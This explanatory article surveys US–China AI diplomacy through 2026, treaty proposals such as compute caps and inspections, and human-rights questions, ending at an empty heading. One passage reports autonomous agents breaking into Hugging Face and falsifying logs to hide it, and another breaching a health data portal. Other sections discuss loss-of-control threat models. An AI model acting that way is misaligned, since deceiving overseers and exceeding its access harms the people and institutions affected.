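# AI agreements between rival states, and whether they can include human rights commitments

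## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

An AI agreement between rival states is an understanding in which governments competing to build artificial intelligence accept a common rule about it, share information on its dangers, or promise to warn each other when something goes wrong. The United States and China are the main case. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Since then the two governments have produced a one-sentence statement on nuclear weapons, started a dialogue within their trade negotiations, planned an emergency line, and reached a spoken understanding about military decisions, none of which is a treaty. Governments and scholars disagree about how much further such rivals could go. They also disagree about whether an AI agreement should include human rights commitments, since a state can use the same technology to watch and censor its own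 people.

Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of developing them. These systems are difficult to negotiate over because they have many uses. For example, a system that writes software well can also search a foreign network for weaknesses.

An agreement between states is a binding agreement, or treaty, if they intend international law to govern it, whatever title they give it. A non-binding agreement, or political commitment, is a declaration or understanding that states promise to follow without intending to create a legal duty. A government that breaks a political commitment may lose trust and cooperation, but nobody gains a legal claim against it.

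Agreements of both kinds can include provisions that help them last. Verification is checking whether another party is keeping an agreement, for instance by inspecting a site. A review conference is a scheduled meeting at which the parties examine how they have carried out an agreement and whether to change it; the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold one every five years. An incident channel is an agreed line of communication for warning another state of a dangerous AI event. A rights commitment is a promise in an international text to respect or protect human rights, which can range from a line in the preamble to a duty with a remedy for the person wronged.

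### Why these two states matter most

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and lead American official in the AI talks, calls the two countries "the number one and the number two AI powers in the world", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. The same newspaper reports that Chinese products are quickly catching up with the most advanced American ones. American officials and companies allege that Chinese firms made this progress through distillation, which means training their own systems on the outputs of American ones. Beijing rejects the charge as groundless. China's industry ministry counts more than 6,600 AI ventures and values the industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion), according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, though these figures measure the breadth of the industry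 more than how advanced its best models are. Almost all Chinese models are open-source, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. Anyone can download and alter such a model, which makes it hard to keep the original developer's safeguards in place. A pact that left out both countries would therefore miss the most important developers, and a pact with only one of them would require that country to hold back while its nearest competitor did not.

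AI accidents also cross borders. VOA, the broadcaster funded by the US government, reports that during a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have had to guess whether a lab had lost control of its software or the US government had ordered an attack.

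### From Geneva to Beijing

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 dealt mainly with military uses of AI, and MacCarthy and Schonander say it went poorly. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, a White House special assistant, and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation drifted to politics and trade, and MacCarthy and Schonander mention no agreed text. They blame the mismatch between the delegations. They may be right, but this explanation also supports their argument that the new talks should be an exchange among technical specialists. Chinese officials may also have raised trade because they had come to discuss it, in which case better-matched delegations would have changed less than MacCarthy and Schonander hope.

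In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was not a formal agreement, and neither president made his restraint conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the diplomats negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not the policy, which each government had already adopted for its own reasons.

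If they are right, the statement needed no verification, because neither side was giving anything up. It also changed little, and it holds only as long as both governments keep thinking the same way. The sentence does not define control. On a literal reading, a president with a few minutes to approve a strike that software has detected, assessed and planned would still be the one deciding.

Official talks resumed only after Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing of 13 to 15 May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software and would not be released to the public. Anthropic instead set up a programme to help selected organisations secure their systems. It included no Chinese institutions, and the company's chief executive refused a Chinese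 think tank's request for access to the model. Chinese officials therefore had a new reason to want talks, because they could not examine an American tool that could find vulnerabilities in software everywhere. They had not had this reason two years earlier.

The two governments described the result of the visit differently. Bessent said that they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep nonstate actors from getting advanced models. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. The dialogue survived, but it is only a series of meetings, whereas a protocol would contain practices that a government could follow or ignore. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a White House fact sheet of 17 May, covers the relationship as a whole and refers to a "constructive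 relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity.

Interpretations of the visit also differed. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's editors wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford. Their caution was fair, since in July MacCarthy and Schonander were still discussing who should take part and repeating a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. On 7 September, asked whether an AI dialogue was coming, the Chinese side said only that the two countries were in communication on the subject, according to *中美将举行人工智能对话* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal China.com.cn.

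### The September talks and the two texts

The dialogue opened on 20 September 2026 during a trade negotiation. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents. He also wanted what he called a shared vision of common goals and common threats. Greer said US export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI.

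Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry gave its own account. Its spokesman said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). "First" is accurate for that mechanism but doesn't count the Geneva talks. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) also mentioned the trade setting in its subtitle.

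The White House and the State Department led the American side in Geneva. Now the lead officials on both sides also negotiate tariffs, farm purchases and minerals. They meet often and their presidents listen to them, which was perhaps not true of the Geneva delegations. But they are not specialists in testing AI systems or in military command. A trade dispute could also end the AI talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

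Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the Friday night, the White House released a fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) quotes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, a report for the news site Axios. Beijing did not comment at once, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a press report reprinted by ChinaTechNews.com. The state news agency Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments published no joint text, so readers have to compare the two accounts.

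| Point | White House fact sheet, 25 September (quoted by Berkowitz) | Chinese account, 26 September (Xinhua) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | an exchange of views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Emergency line | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
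| What to call the technology | both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" or "SI" | no mention of any such agreement |

The accounts match almost phrase for phrase on substance, which suggests that the negotiators had agreed the wording. They differ on the name. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports. Chinese officials and state media kept using the ordinary term. On 29 September a government spokesperson referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Bessent had told reporters in New York, less than a week before the fact sheet, that the body was "going to be called the US-China AI dialogue". "Super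 intelligence" is Trump's preferred term, and the most likely explanation is that the White House added it at the end.

The disagreement over names does little harm for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, though many researchers reserve the term for systems that surpass people in every field. If the two governments ever wrote down duties, they would have to decide whether those duties covered the systems companies sell today or only much stronger ones, and the two names would imply different answers.

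A more serious problem is that neither account makes clear which incidents would be grave enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz points out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules obliging major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without such rules, a government might have nothing to report because it would not know what had happened in a company's laboratory. *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. The texts support that description, as the two governments agreed to meet again and to set up a line. According to CBS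 News, they also promised to speed up separate work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

### Shenzhen and the round planned for 27 November

Speaking in New York on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The quotation comes from *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), ChinaTechNews.com's reprint of The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release is a more specific topic than "risks and benefits", and companies in both countries deal with it every time they launch a model, but Bessent's speech gave only the American expectation for the talks.

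Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. In its summary of the meeting, the Chinese government called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and did not mention the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

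A day later, on 20 November, Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the major achievements of the trip. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, observes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account includes keeping the technology under human control but nothing about limits on military systems. That account is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it. The only public source for the agreement is therefore a member of one government, who was presenting the trip as a success.

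It is also unclear exactly what rule Bessent was describing. He gave three versions of it in a single interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

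These rules would require very different things. A ban on any military decision without a human would cover a drone choosing its target. A rule requiring a human decision only to launch major operations would let machines select targets by themselves once a general had given the order. The Czech report raises the same question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

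Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to speed up their decisions and so act before an adversary can. The strict version would take away some of that speed, because a person would have to approve every step. The loose version would require governments to give up almost nothing, since few would want software to start a war on its own. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers far more than the 2024 sentence, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but both presidents affirmed the wording in 2024.

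A second round of the dialogue had been promised in September for no later than the end of November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site udn, said the two sides had formally confirmed the round for 27 November. They were preparing it within the trade consultations, it said, and their teams had been in touch several times about the agenda, participants and topics. Three days before that date, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still gave only the month. No report has been found of a meeting on the 27th or of any result, so the round remains unconfirmed and may have been postponed.

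The presidents are still due to meet in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that in the week after Shenzhen, China's Commerce Ministry extended its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals. The chip dispute had therefore not yet broken the trade truce that the AI talks rely on.

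### Verification, review and rights in the record

The incident channel is the only mechanism in the two countries' AI agreements so far. In September both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish it. By the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times was describing an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation were unclear. The weaker wording may only reflect the reporter's caution, but nobody has announced that the channel is operating.

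The agreements include no verification. This hardly matters for much of what was agreed, because a promise to hold a meeting is easy to check: each side can see whether the other attends. The two promises about conduct, the nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding, are harder to check. An outsider cannot tell from a missile launch or an air raid how much of the decision a person made, so verification would require some view into the other side's command systems. Neither government has publicly proposed such access.

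The United States and China have also not scheduled a review conference. The dialogue rounds and frequent summits could partly serve that purpose, since each side can use them to ask what happened to earlier promises, but no published text requires the other to answer. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that a key test of the Shenzhen summit would be whether the leaders' earlier agreements turned into working arrangements. He thought frequent summits were valuable when they built enough institutional capacity that presidents did not have to step into every dispute. The AI dialogue does not yet have that capacity, because it still depends on the two presidents getting along.

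The published AI passages do not mention human rights, even in a preamble. The nearest language is "human control" and "human judgment", which concern whether a person or a machine makes a decision and do not protect the people it affects. A government could keep such a promise in full and still use AI for surveillance and censorship, as long as an official was in charge. Both states had already signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, a multilateral text on AI safety that does mention human rights, so a refusal to sign any AI document that mentions them cannot explain the omission from their bilateral texts.

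## Three views of how much rivals can agree on

The September texts commit the two governments to a meeting and an emergency line. Researchers who fear that advanced AI could escape human control consider this far too little and have drafted treaties that would cap how powerful a system anyone may build. Many specialists in US–China relations would rather start with non-binding technical exchanges. Others think two countries competing this closely will manage little beyond talk. One alternative is to write the rules among American allies.

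The camps overlap. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives one of the clearest arguments for expecting little agreement, but he has also called for agreements that would constrain both countries.

### A ban above a fixed size

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete agreement of fifteen articles, with commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft would forbid anyone from building it until it can be built safely, which they think might take decades.

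Scher and colleagues base their case on loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Engineers train modern models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training sets billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can yet interpret those numbers well enough to know what goals the model has acquired. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would plausibly kill everyone, either to remove a threat or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

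If they are right, a state that won the race to an uncontrollable superintelligence would die along with the loser, whereas a state that gets ahead in a nuclear race gains something because its weapons do what it wants. Each government should therefore prefer a joint halt to winning, however little it trusts the other. But it has much less reason to halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused with no enforcement elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. On this argument, halting makes sense only if every other country halts too, which is why they want a binding agreement with inspections.

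The argument depends on how large the risk is and on whether leaders fear it more than domination by a rival. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance would justify a halt. A president who accepted that figure might still race if he thought a rival with superintelligence would certainly dominate his country. Scher and colleagues admit that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree.

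#### Limits on training and chips

Nobody can tell before training how capable a model will be. Article IV therefore limits training compute, which inspectors can count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

- Up to 10²² FLOP, developers may train freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must first disclose their code, their data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present and approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
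- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the ban on further training starts at 10²³ FLOP.

A Chinese inspector could therefore stop a medium-sized training run in California, and an American could stop one in Hangzhou. The ban would also have covered many models that already existed when MIRI published the draft. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so no government could recall them. Under the draft, people could still run them, and only large modifications would be banned.

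The compute limits would be hard to enforce if governments did not know where the chips were. Article V requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. The number also follows from the training limits. At half its peak speed in a low-precision number format, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. A hidden cluster just under the limit would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where training is prohibited.

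Each government would have 120 days to register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in its large clusters. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are. Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but sales to buyers outside the agreement would be refused by default.

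#### Limits on research

Article VIII restricts research because a compute limit weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 81 over four years. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, barely above the level at which monitoring begins, and eventually a home computer would be enough.

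The article would therefore restrict research on how to train general-purpose systems much more efficiently, how to train them across many small, scattered clusters, and how to make better AI chips. Researchers could still build specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or robotics. Scher and colleagues regard the restriction as unfortunate but necessary. Each government would set up an agency to penalise forbidden research, and American and Chinese officials could interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which makes oversight sound manageable, but smaller groups elsewhere could also find a better algorithm.

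#### Enforcement, entry and exit

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, with a technical body beneath it. Members could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. As drafted, either government could block an inspection of its own territory, so the rule is weakest in the most important case. A refusal would still look suspicious, and both governments would still have their own intelligence services.

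Article XII is harsher. It lets a member take "Protective Actions" if a state or company is trying to build superintelligence. These start with sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort may include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The other members promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action or treat it as aggression. Read literally, this would oblige the United States to accept a Chinese strike on an American data centre that was seriously breaking the rules, and China to accept an American strike in the same circumstances. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this.

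The draft has no article on ratification or on what must happen for the agreement to take effect, although several deadlines run from the date it does. It covers the incentives to join more fully. Only members could own large chip clusters, and they could press non-members with sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could have an arrangement like its nuclear one, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

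A member could leave on 12 months' notice but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters. All members could attend a review conference every three years, but only the council could amend the text. The preamble does not mention human rights. The main protection for individuals is for whistleblowers, and members would have to offer them asylum or humanitarian protection. For example, a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret training run could seek refuge in the United States.

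Scher and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical gradual route. It starts with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The second stage includes secure lines between officials, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations over limits follow. The September 2026 incident channel resembles the secure lines in the second stage.

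Delay makes the plan harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously dangerous to run, so a treaty could focus on restricting the training of new ones. They warned that once a dangerous model existed, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 ran on models OpenAI had already trained, so a cap on new training would not have stopped them.

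### Conditional treaties and the nuclear models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let large training runs continue unless tests showed an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The treaty would also set a compute threshold, but crossing it would trigger audits. Government testing bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, would examine a model several times during its development, with access to its inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to report how much compute their customers used.

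This treaty would restrict developers much less than MIRI's, as long as their models passed the required tests. But those tests do not yet work well enough. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the result, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. MIRI's fixed ban avoids this problem, but it would also forbid harmless large models.

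Trust between governments is another difficulty. The most sensitive tests require security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results. The US government, for example, would have to believe a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that inspections by an international body could reduce suspicion.

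Other proposed treaties have quite different thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets a very low one. Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and his colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI proposed higher ones. Scholefield and colleagues give the figures for these four proposals, and the table also includes MIRI's.

| Proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it |
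|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | International limits begin; in a related proposal, only a joint multinational laboratory may train above 10²⁴ |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Training needs approval; a ban applies above 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train; a ban applies above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Firms need a licence, and member states restrict trade in AI products with states that fail certification |
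| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Test results decide whether development may continue |

The highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest, partly because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues name no figure and would let the safety institutes set and revise one. They also reject an exemption for a joint laboratory.

Much of this work borrows from nuclear arms control. Miotti and Wasil note that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has supported an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, seals and about 1,400 cameras. An AI equivalent would monitor data centres. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return receive access to peaceful nuclear technology. MIRI's draft offers a similar exchange,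 in which only members may use AI chips, under supervision.

The comparison is weaker for the United States and China because the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons, whereas MIRI's limits would apply to both countries. A closer precedent is the series of treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles and inspected each other's sites. The NPT also failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues believe that a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal. Nuclear inspectors account for physical material, but a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so AI inspectors would mostly have to watch the chips.

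### Calls in 2026 to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), the essay set out three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. A company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, and a slowdown by American companies alone would help Chinese ones.

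The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning Washington think tank, urged the two governments to use the September dialogue to discuss their fears about loss of control and to start talking openly about moderating the speed of AI development, though it expected no treaty. Neither government's published account of the September agreement mentions the speed of development.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then published an essay on 22 November arguing that people could hardly keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him asking AI researchers to leave the "default path", which is much less than proposing a treaty. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

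Calls to slow down from people inside the companies carry some weight because those people know the technology and would lose money by slowing down. Chinese officials may read the calls differently, since a coordinated slowdown would preserve American companies' lead. They may also remember Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos. Anyone proposing a pacing agreement would therefore have to explain to Beijing how a country that is behind could ever catch up, which "pace the frontier" does not address.

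### Parallel restraint without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander think it is a mistake to treat the talks as a negotiation. They favor an approach they call "parallel", a word they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Each government would adopt a safety measure because it found the measure useful, whatever the other did. The two would tell each other what they had learned and could announce a shared position once both held it, as Biden and Xi did on nuclear weapons in 2024.

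China has its own reasons to test whether an AI model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, since a Chinese terrorist could misuse a Chinese model in Shanghai. If American experts explained a better version of such a test, China could adopt it the next day and owe nothing in return. The United States would not need to check for cheating, because neither side would have promised the other anything.

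MacCarthy and Schonander propose a short agenda in which experts would compare ways of assessing three dangers: cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and unreliable systems whose mistakes could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would also discuss how to reduce these dangers, for example by keeping a model inside a secure environment during tests. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict its open-source models. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the two governments to aim for shared norms, so their approach would leave little room for a rights commitment.

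MacCarthy and Schonander consider other cautious proposals too ambitious. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, has suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until regular contact had restored some trust. The meetings might eventually grow into a wider network of specialist officials with no power to regulate.

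Support for starting small is broad. Before the May summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the administration was right to put AI on the agenda. It expected Chinese models to match Mythos's ability to find security flaws before long, and warned that people could misuse either country's models to cause harm anywhere. *Ahead of Beijing*, by Steven Kelly, who served on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall, the first director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, describes preparatory meetings in Shanghai and Beijing about loss of control. Groups like MIRI are therefore not alone in fearing it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home.

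Bessent came close to this approach in his speech of 10 November, when he said he hoped to share testing methods. According to The Straits Times, he also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but told his audience to have no illusions about the differences.

In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus prize essay, University of Kansas undergraduate Charlie Andrade argues for moving faster. He says tariffs failed to separate the two economies partly because thousands of firms rerouted their trade through other countries. In contrast, only about two dozen laboratories work at the frontier of AI, and governments can summon their chief executives by name. He proposes shared tests before release for three red lines: no AI that improves itself without human approval, no help with weapons of mass destruction, and no autonomous cyberattacks.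 Andrade accepts that the opportunity for such an agreement is shrinking. His point about the small number of laboratories is useful, but it applies less well to open-source models.

Parallel restraint can produce only the measures that each government would take anyway, once well informed. These include many useful measures, such as better tests, but not those that each side would take only if the other did the same, such as slowing down. A supporter of MIRI's draft would say that this leaves out the main danger. MacCarthy and Schonander could reply that a government has to believe in a danger before it will accept a treaty about it, and that exchanging evidence might create that belief.

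### Little beyond talk

McGuire said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the current relationship allows, VOA reports. He thinks the United States has an advantage in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

That combination makes limits unattractive to both countries. The leader fears that any pause will erase its narrow margin, and the follower fears that a cap will fix it in second place just before it draws level. A much larger gap would make limits easier to accept, because the leader could slow down safely and the follower would lose little under a cap. McGuire thinks the two should still talk, because talks help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

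He is pessimistic about present conditions, but MacCarthy and Schonander quote him setting a more ambitious goal of safety agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls to keep China as far behind as possible, and believes these would not rule out cooperation on safety. If the narrow gap between the two countries is the obstacle, widening it might eventually make Beijing more willing to accept limits. It might equally convince Chinese leaders that the safety talks, like the controls, are meant to hold China back. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators generally expect further curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

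Before the May summit, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York organisation, gave a related reason for low expectations. NCAFP (2026) described the calmer relationship as a pause in which both sides prepare for the next round of their rivalry. The United States would look for other suppliers of processed rare earths, while China would try to end its reliance on advanced American technology. Each would also build new ways to put pressure on the other. If so, good relations between the presidents are not evidence that a deal on frontier AI is near.

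The Trump administration has also rejected international rules in principle. VOA reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed watching. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) traces this position to a belief that one country can win the AI race for good. The administration subtitled its AI plan "Winning the Race". If one country will win and then dominate, a treaty that slows the leader is a bad deal for that country. Biden officials had treated AI as a race that a country could lead but never finally win, which left more reason to manage shared dangers.

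Werbach himself thinks the two countries can cooperate on frontier safety, but he identifies a problem that would outlast Trump. Many dangerous uses of AI are also useful to armies and spies. A system that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to American agencies but threatens the United States if China has it. Neither government is likely to give up that ability. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that having many agencies with overlapping duties may also hold back the dialogue, and sooner than mistrust does.

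### A partnership without the rival

If rivals can agree on so little, the United States could write rules with its allies. MacCarthy and Schonander mention an idea raised at a 2026 meeting of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, for an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. They would keep it separate from the talks with China. Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" similarly proposed that democracies build a lead together and limit their adversaries' access to advanced chips. Scher and colleagues cite that essay as an example of racing ahead while slowing opponents. Amodei's 2026 call for global cooperation puts much more weight on coordination, though a government could pursue both approaches.

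The case for a partnership is that allies already share intelligence and trade sensitive goods with each other. They could agree on stricter tests than China would accept. They also control much of the supply chain for advanced chips, and if they restricted trade with countries that ignored their rules, outsiders would have a reason to comply. Trager and colleagues' proposal works this way, although they designed it for any state willing to meet the standard.

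Smaller arrangements of this kind exist. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in November 2024 without China among its first members. Anthropic's programme for securing software against Mythos grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. But the United States has not always trusted its allies. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. It later lifted the controls on one, but by mid-July still reserved the stronger one for approved American users. A real partnership would require the United States to share more with its allies.

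China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, as Asia Times reports. Two blocs might each keep order among their members, but they would leave the most dangerous competition, between Washington and Beijing, without common rules.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of extinction is worth running to avoid domination by a rival. Much of it turns on questions that evidence can inform:

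- How likely is loss of control, and do leaders in Washington and Beijing believe in it strongly enough to accept a cost?
- Can one government tell whether the other is training a forbidden model without learning its military and commercial secrets?
- Have rivals accepted limits on a technology while the race was still close, or only after one side had a secure lead or both had stopped gaining from it?
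- Do states keep non-binding promises about as well as treaties, and do small understandings grow into larger ones or take their place?
- When something goes wrong, do governments use an emergency line, and do they tell the truth on it?
- Does an agreement among allies draw the excluded rival in over time, or does the rival build its own bloc?

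## The arguments for and against including human rights

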